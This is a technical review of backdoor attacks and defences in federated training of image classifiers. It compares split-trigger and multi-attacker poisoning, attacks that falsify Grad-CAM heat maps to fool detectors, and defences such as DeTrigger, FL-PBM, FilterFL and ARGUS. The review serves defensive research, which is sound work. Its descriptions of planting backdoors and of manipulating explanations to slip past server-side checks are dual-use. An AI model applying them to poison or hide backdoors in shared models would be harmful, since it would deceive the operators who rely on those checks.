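In a distributed backdoor attack, several malicious clients each train on one piece of the trigger, and the global model learns to respond to the complete trigger. Many papers have reported that this makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one planted by a single client. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of these attacks in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete trigger. The original comparison was between four attackers and one, so the advantage could have come from the extra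 attackers.

The study used 875 training runs to separate the two effects. In the main experiments, 100 clients had non-IID data (α = 0.5), ten of them took part in each round, and the trigger consisted of four short bars. The attack had three versions: one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers each with the complete trigger, and four attackers with one bar each.

Adding attackers raised attack success in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. The largest average increase came from using 14 attackers instead of four. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

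Lian and colleagues also repeated the setting in which the attack first appeared. After 100 further rounds with honest clients only, the split-trigger attack retained 8.5 points more attack success than a single attacker who had submitted one poisoned update. Four attackers using the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker who submitted four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the group of four. Retained attack success depended on the number of poisoned updates. Coduri's brain-scan results fit this explanation, since a second malicious client made the backdoor far more reliable without adding poisoned images.

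The effect of splitting depended on where the bars were. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, splitting lowered attack success after the honest rounds by 9.6 points when the bars were close together and raised it by 16.6 points when they were in the four corners of the image.

Splitting the trigger also changed what the model learned. For models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate. For models trained on the complete trigger, the median was 19%, though they did not need all four pieces either.

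### What a split trigger means for explanation-based tests

Lian and colleagues tested no explanation-based defence, so the effects on heat maps are again inferred. A filter that inspects images would have to find several small triggers instead of one. A single bar on a CIFAR-10 image has six pixels, or 0.6% of the image, which a coarse map could miss. Removing most of the trigger may also not be enough. Februus worked well against a trigger in several pieces, but in that test the attacker had trained the network on all the pieces together. A network trained on separate pieces might still predict the attacker's label if Februus left one of them in place.

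If a server examines one client at a time, splitting the trigger should make little difference on a clean probe image, which contains none of the pieces. If the probe contains the complete trigger, each malicious client's map should be brightest on that client's own piece, so the server would see several unusual maps that do not resemble one another. A method that looks for a group of similar malicious maps might fail to link them. An autoencoder, however, might reconstruct four different odd maps less accurately than four copies of the same one, so splitting could make the attackers easier to detect. The closest measurement comes from defences that use no explanations. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust accepted updates trained on single pieces slightly less often than updates trained on the complete trigger.

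Adding attackers matters more, because each extra one raises the cut-offs that GradCAM-AE and RAB²-DEF use.

Random selection of clients also makes comparisons harder. With four malicious clients among 100 and ten clients per round, a round includes no malicious client 65% of the time, exactly one 30% and two or more only 5%. The server could therefore seldom compare two pieces of the trigger in the same round. The same client would also seldom be selected twice in quick succession, which undermines GradCAM-AE's rule of two flags in three rounds. A client selected for the voting round has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of having missed both earlier rounds. It can then have at most one flag, so the server would accept its update however strange its map looked. A server that selects clients at random should count flags over each client's last few appearances instead of over the last few rounds.

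Lian and colleagues also looked at 15 papers that used the distributed attack to evaluate defences or as a baseline for new attacks. None reported whether single pieces of the trigger still worked after the defence. Tests of explanation-based defences would need to report this and include pieces that are far apart.

### When the attacker changes the explanation

Attackers who know that defenders will inspect heat maps can also manipulate the maps. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know how the defence works. In single models, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* replaced the Grad-CAM maps of marked images with a false pattern while the model still classified 89.3% of those images correctly, compared with the original model's accuracy of 91.9%. In federated training, *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues,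 2025) shifted the global model's Grad-CAM maps so that their brightest areas overlapped with those of a clean model by only 35.5%, while 98.6% of predictions on CIFAR-10 stayed the same.

The federated figure is for training with half the clients malicious. When a tenth were malicious, the overlap was 66.3%. The paper's abstract describes the largest effect as a reduction of "up to 35%", but the detailed results show a fall from 100% to 35.5%, a reduction of almost two thirds.

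Neither of these results involves a wrong prediction. The danger for a backdoor detector comes from attacks that combine a false explanation with a false label. When *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* combined the two, SentiNet's mask hardly overlapped with the trigger, which explains why the detector's accuracy fell close to guessing.

A change in the global model's explanations would be particularly hard to detect by comparing clients, because it might distort all their maps in the same way, so that none would stand out. Riya and colleagues suggest that the server could keep some images of its own and check whether their maps change from one round to the next, but they did not test this. Ordinary training also changes the maps, so the server would need to know how much change to expect.

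### Would different explanation methods help?

An attacker who can falsify Grad-CAM may not be able to falsify every other explanation method at the same time. Hou and colleagues' defence, which distributes filters at random, relies on a similar idea.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* provides some evidence for this. It found that a model altered to mislead one explanation method generally did not mislead others. The exception was a mild tendency for the manipulation to carry over between Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance scores back through the network layer by layer. The paper therefore proposes checking whether several methods agree. It did not test such a combination, and it predicts that an attacker could target several methods at once.

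Riya and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They also compared maps from three methods unrelated to Grad-CAM, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. The score was as low as 0.22 for plain gradients, 0.32 for DeepLIFT and 0.51 for integrated gradients, although the predictions had not changed. These example values show that changing the explanation method is not a dependable remedy, but they do not show how often each method would fail.

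The two studies may disagree because they changed different things. A manipulation aimed at one explanation method's formula can leave the other methods unaffected. But if the model itself has begun to rely on other parts of the image, every accurate method should show a change, and the new maps correctly describe a worse model. Agreement among several methods would then confirm what the model relies on, but not whether an attacker was responsible.

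The single-model study also found that hiding a backdoor from an explanation method required larger changes to the model's weights than planting an ordinary backdoor. In federated learning, those changes would have to be part of the client's update, where the server could measure them. An attacker who makes the heat map look normal may therefore make the update more unusual, which would be a reason to check both. Neither study tested the two checks together.

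## Practical conditions and comparison with defences that use no explanations

Heat maps can also change when nobody is attacking. Federated averaging combines models that learned from different data, and this could distort the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to build its maps. If it did, any defence based on those maps would be less reliable even when all clients are honest.

### Grad-CAM after honest federated training

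Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, tested this with a detector of deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face. Their dataset, FaceForensics++, contains 1,000 real videos and 5,000 fakes made by five methods. They trained the same network once on the pooled data and four times by federated averaging with five honest clients, using a different Dirichlet parameter α each time. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for the label "fake" on 12,037 test images.

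Their main measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), tests whether the bright region matters to the model. It covers the brightest 10% of pixels, then the brightest 20%, and so on up to 100%, and averages the loss of confidence:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(f_0 - f_k)$$

Here $f_0$ is the model's confidence in "fake" for the original image, and $f_k$ is its confidence with the brightest $10k$% of pixels covered. If confidence starts at 0.9, drops to 0.5 at the first step and stays at 0.4 for the other nine, the AOPC is (0.4 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.49. The second measure is the IoU between the brightest fifth of the federated model's map and that of the centralised model's.

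| Training | Accuracy | Mean AOPC | IoU with the centralised map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.31% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.166 | 0.513 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.108 | 0.547 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.049 | 0.534 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.42% | −0.010 | 0.132 |

Federated training did not generally make the maps worse. The federated model's AOPC was higher than the centralised model's at α = 1.0 and 0.5 and somewhat lower at 0.3, although the paper's conclusion counts 0.3 among the settings that match or exceed the centralised model. In all three settings, the two models' maps shared about 70% of their brightest area. At α = 0.1 they shared 23%, close to the 20% expected for two regions of this size placed at random.

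At α = 0.1, the AOPC is only one percentage point below zero and varied far less between images than in the other settings, so the model's confidence hardly depended on which pixels were covered. Shahid and Mehboob call the maps misleading because the AOPC is negative, but the model may just have learned little. If the test images have the same proportion of fakes as the videos, always answering "fake" would be 83% accurate, which is better than this model.

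The study does not isolate the effect of federation. Its most even setting, α = 1.0, is still moderately non-IID by Nguyen and colleagues' classification, and it has no second centralised model to show how much maps differ between two ordinary training runs. The AOPC differences are also hard to interpret because the average includes real faces. Each model's confidence that these are fake starts near zero and can hardly fall, so real faces lower the average by an amount that depends on how the model reacts to a half-covered face. Covering random pixels for comparison would have shown how much of the score was due to the map.

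The paper also reports a perfect rank correlation between α and the change in AOPC (p < 0.001). With only four settings, however, a correlation this perfect has a 1 in 24 probability of arising by chance, so the evidence for a steady trend is much weaker than the reported p-value implies.

### Why honest clients set off alarms

A server looking for attackers compares the clients' models before averaging, when they differ most. In the deepfake example, a client whose fakes were mostly made with one method learns the traces that method leaves, while another client learns different traces. Their maps for the same face may differ even though both clients are honest. A client may also have no examples of the probe's class, which probably explains the blank maps that led GradCAM-AE to flag four honest clients.

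*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) measures how many honest updates a detector can lose this way. Its system, ARGUS, is for decentralised learning, in which participants exchange models with their neighbours without a server. Each participant uses gradients to search every model it receives for a possible trigger. With two attackers among 16 participants, rejecting every model in which the search found a possible trigger stopped the backdoor, but it also discarded 43.5% of updates when the data were IID and 82% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.25, accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than when an oracle rejected only the attackers' updates.

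ARGUS reduces these false alarms by having neighbours compare the triggers they recovered from the same model. Real triggers looked similar to different participants, while false ones looked like random specks that depended on each participant's images. Requiring agreement reduced rejections at α = 0.25 from 82% to 14%, about the same as for the oracle. The attack success rate was 6.9%, compared with 78.0% without a defence.

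A server could use the same idea by splitting its images into two sets and acting only on irregularities that appear in both. This should remove noise, but it would not help an honest client that lacks a class, because that client's maps would look unusual in both sets. The rejection rates may also be lower at a server, since the participants in ARGUS had at most one test image per class for the search.

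### Individual updates and clean images

GradCAM-AE, LayerCAM-AE, SHERPA and RAB²-DEF all run images through each client's model, so none works with ordinary secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update. In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues also say that defences that rely on a trusted server conflict with modern privacy technologies. Their defence, for models that learn from graphs, has each honest participant clean the global model it downloads.

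One compromise is SAFELearning, which, according to *FL-PBM*, combines secure aggregation with random grouping of clients and reveals only part of the parameters. If a server could see each group's average, it could compute one heat map per group. But in a group of ten equally weighted clients, one attacker's change to the weights would shrink to a tenth of its size in the average, and excluding the group would also exclude nine honest clients.

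Detectors that check inputs at the clients, such as the filters of Hou and colleagues, avoid the problem, but they cannot identify the client that planted the backdoor.

The server also needs images that resemble the clients' data. GradCAM-AE needs only one, while RAB²-DEF needs thousands with labels. A server that coordinates hospitals or phones may not have these images, and asking clients for them would undermine the purpose of federated learning, which is to keep data with the clients. SHERPA can work without real images, but a map computed from a blank input may show little about how a model processes real ones.

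Small reference sets can be unreliable. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) cites a defence that inspects clients' gradients and produced up to 51.5% false alarms when its reference set was small.

### DeTrigger: recovering a trigger from clean images

A backdoor is hard to detect from heat maps of clean images because the absent trigger contributes nothing to the prediction. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by calculating which changes to a clean image would push the model towards another label.

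In the toy model of a "7", the backdoored client's explanation of a clean 7 looked normal, but the gradient at the position of the missing white patch is still 10, because adding the patch would raise the score by 10. In real networks, however, a neuron that is completely inactive passes on no gradient, so the method needs the trigger's neurons to respond at least slightly to some of the clean images.

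Input gradients are also an explanation method, the one that Lin and colleagues' benchmark calls backpropagation. DeTrigger uses them to search for a trigger instead of explaining a prediction, so it lies on the border between the two kinds of defence. For each client's model and each possible target label, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient at the input pixels for 10 to 1,000 clean images and keeps only the changes that favour the target label. It softens the model's output probabilities first, which makes the trigger stand out more clearly.
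2. It averages the results over the images, so that details of individual images tend to cancel out, and keeps the strongest pixels as a candidate trigger.
3. It inserts the candidate into the images and repeats the calculation to refine it.
4. It checks whether the candidate is compact, because real patches usually are.
5. It pastes compact candidates onto clean images. If the predictions change to the target label, it flags the client, then tries the same trigger on the other clients' models to find attackers it missed.

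The fourth step uses total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\right)$$

On a black background, four white pixels in a square block have a total variation of 8, while four isolated ones have 16. DeTrigger treats a low value as suspicious. In the experiments, some honest clients also had low values and some attackers had high ones, so the paste test in the fifth step is essential.

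DeTrigger prunes the models of the clients it flags instead of excluding those clients. It runs the recovered trigger through each flagged model, zeroes the weights that respond most strongly to it, and includes the pruned model in the average.

In DeTrigger's main experiments, 25 of 100 clients were malicious, the data were non-IID (α = 0.5), and the trigger was a small red square. Pruning reduced attack success by up to 98.9% across the combinations of dataset and network, with little effect on clean accuracy. DeTrigger blocked only about 60% of attacks with a single clean image, but did markedly better with ten. Lee and colleagues do not report what share of malicious clients DeTrigger caught or how many honest ones it flagged. Those figures would be useful because ARGUS, which adapted its search from DeTrigger, raised false alarms.

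DeTrigger took about 0.71 seconds per round to check 50 clients. Neural Cleanse, an older method that recovers triggers by optimisation, took 251 times as long, or about three minutes. Simple rules were faster than DeTrigger, and the median rule took less than a quarter as long.

DeTrigger worked on patches of several colours and shapes, though it reproduced triggers made of separate pieces less accurately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose a trigger with high total variation to avoid detection. They suggest adjusting the threshold, but this would presumably send more honest clients to the paste test.

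### FL-PBM: cleaning the data before training

FL-PBM tries to remove triggered images from a client's data before the client trains on them. *FL-PBM* calls one of its steps a saliency map, but computes it from the images alone, without a model, so it does not explain a prediction. The method processes each class separately:

1. It temporarily adds a harmless pattern to all the images as a baseline for comparison.
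2. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises each image by the few directions in which the images vary most.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the images into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, FL-PBM treats the larger one as clean and discards the smaller.
4. The main direction of variation among the discarded images shows which pixels probably contain the trigger.
5. FL-PBM blurs those pixels in the retained images that most resemble the discarded ones.

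The tests used ten classes each of German and Belgian road signs, with a partly transparent triangle in the corner as the trigger. Malicious clients made up 30% of those selected in each round. After 200 rounds, the attack success rate was between 0% and about 5% with the defence, whereas plain averaging often left it at 90% to 100%. Clean accuracy was about 86% to 90% on non-IID data and at least 93% on IID data.

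With FL-PBM, the server needs neither individual updates nor clean images, but it has to trust software running on the attacker's device. FL-PBM therefore runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor where the device's owner cannot alter the program. That protection would also have to cover training and uploading, because otherwise a malicious client could let FL-PBM clean its data and then upload a different model. FL-PBM also assumes that the larger group of images in a class is clean, so it would discard the clean images if most of the class contained the trigger.

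The same group later described cleaning before training as static, because it happens only once and attackers can change their methods afterwards. SCRUB-FL, their newer system, removes the backdoor after training. Each client trains a small image generator on its suspicious samples, and the server averages the generators. The server uses the averaged generator to produce images that resemble triggered ones, then retrains the global model to give every label equal probability on them. The best attack success rate was 3.88%, with clean accuracy above 91%. Because the server uses only averages of the generators, SCRUB-FL might work with secure aggregation. It needs a small set of clean images for retraining.

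### FilterFL: generating the test images

FilterFL starts without clean images. The method first appeared in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), and *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version. The 2023 paper observes that networks learn triggers faster than ordinary classes, so a new backdoor should be prominent in what the global model has learned since the previous round.

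The server first averages all the updates as usual. It then trains a generator to produce, for each label $c$, an image $x_c$ that the new global model recognises and the old one does not, by minimising

$$\gamma\, \text{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x_c)\big) + (1-\gamma)\big(1 - p_{\text{new}}(c \mid x_c)\big)$$

The first term is small when the old model assigns similar probabilities to all labels. The second is small when the new model assigns a high probability to the image belonging to $c$. The number $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

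These images may also contain ordinary features that the model has just learned. A second generator therefore searches for patterns that, like a trigger, change the model's output to $c$ when added to images with other labels. The server then runs each client's model on these patterns, excludes the clients whose models label them $c$ with high confidence, and averages the remaining models.

With 10% of the clients malicious and non-IID data (α = 0.5), FilterFL reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 2.48%, close to the 2.51% measured without an attack. Clean accuracy was 85.46%, compared with 85.52% without an attack. FilterFL does not compare clients with each other, so it does not need an honest majority. When 80% of the clients were malicious, attack success on handwritten digits was 0.85%, although clean accuracy dropped from 98.38% to 93.82% because few clients remained.

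The second generator matters most when the data are non-IID. Without it, clean accuracy on road signs fell from 95.57% to 71.2% at α = 1, which Yang and colleagues attribute to wrongly excluded honest clients. At α = 0.1, attack success rose from 0.48% to 89.69% without it. A detector can evidently confuse newly learned ordinary features with a trigger.

FilterFL also assumes that the previous global model was clean. If that model already contains the backdoor, it responds to the trigger too, so the generator is no longer trained to produce it. FilterFL also did poorly in Herath and colleagues' tests with natural objects as triggers.

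Under secure aggregation, the server could still run both generators, because they use only the old and new global models. It could then reject a suspicious round, but it could not tell which client was responsible.

### Comparing the results

The table sets these three systems beside the server-side defences that use explanations.

| Defence | Clean images at the server | Triggers tested | Attack success without and with the defence | Extra work |
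|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM-AE, LayerCAM-AE | One probe at a time | None; untargeted poisoning only | – | 1.6 seconds per round for 24 clients (LayerCAM-AE) |
| RAB²-DEF | 2,000 to 8,000 | Small cross, white square | 99–100% → about 1% | One explanation per client and test image |
| DeTrigger | 10 to 1,000 | Patches of various shapes and colours | Reduced by up to 98.9% | 0.71 seconds per round for 50 clients |
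| FL-PBM | None | Triangle in the corner | Often 90–100% → about 0–5% | Cleaning by each client before training |
| FilterFL | None | Artificial patterns; natural objects in a later study | 92.8% → 2.5% (CIFAR-10) | Training two generators every round |

Attack success rates from different papers can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks differ in strength. Taking the median of the clients' weights left attack success at 1.74% on CIFAR-10 in the RAB²-DEF experiments but at 61.3% in those of Yang and colleagues. A difference of one or two points between RAB²-DEF and FilterFL therefore doesn't show which defence is better.

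The experiments on DeTrigger, FL-PBM and FilterFL did not compare them with GradCAM-AE, LayerCAM-AE, SHERPA or RAB²-DEF. The experiments on RAB²-DEF did compare it with defences that use no explanations, and one of them, the robust learning rate, removed the backdoor about as well as RAB²-DEF.

Comparing heat maps can detect untargeted poisoning and label flipping as well as backdoors, which is an advantage over searching for triggers. DeTrigger and FilterFL look for a pattern that produces a particular label, so they have nothing to find in an attack without a trigger.

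These results may not hold in a working system. Shahid and Mehboob trained their five clients one after another on a single graphics card, and they point out that real clients drop out and respond late. Real clients' data also differ in ways that a Dirichlet distribution only approximates, such as the compression each platform applies to its videos. These differences could make honest clients' heat maps diverge even when the clients have the same mix of classes.

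### Does a heat map justify excluding a client?

A heat map lets a person check some things that the distance between two updates does not show. If one client's map for a stop sign highlights empty sky while the other maps highlight the sign, anyone can see that the sky is irrelevant. A person can also notice when a map is blank, which suggests a class missing from the client's data more than an attack.

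The map does not show why the model relies on the sky. The client may have planted a backdoor, or it may have photographed all its stop signs on clear days. A normal map does not rule out a backdoor either, since the backdoor can remain inactive on the probe image. High model accuracy does not guarantee a reliable map. At α = 0.3, the deepfake detector was over 94% accurate, but covering the map's bright regions affected its confidence less than it affected the centralised model's.

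People may also trust heat maps too readily. Shahid and Mehboob warn that analysts routinely trust a flagged video because its heat map looks plausible. The crowdworkers often failed to pick out the right trigger, even with interpretability tools. Their task was easier than deciding whether to exclude a client, which also requires judging the client's data.

A recovered trigger is better evidence because the server can test it on every client's model, and anyone with the models can repeat the test. A heat map can reveal the trigger if the probe image contains it, but otherwise the server needs a search like DeTrigger's or FilterFL's. A client whose model responds to the trigger may still be honest, because the model may have inherited the backdoor from an earlier global model, so the timing of the test matters.

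Excluding even a proven attacker can harm the global model. Lee and colleagues set up an example with ten clients in which only the five attackers had images of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding the attackers reduced attack success from 50.25% to 2.02%, but it also reduced accuracy on those digits from 90.07% to 37.53%. Pruning the suspicious weights keeps more of what such clients have learned, and it does less harm when the accused client is honest. In their example, an honest model that DeTrigger pruned by mistake still separated the ordinary classes almost as well as before.
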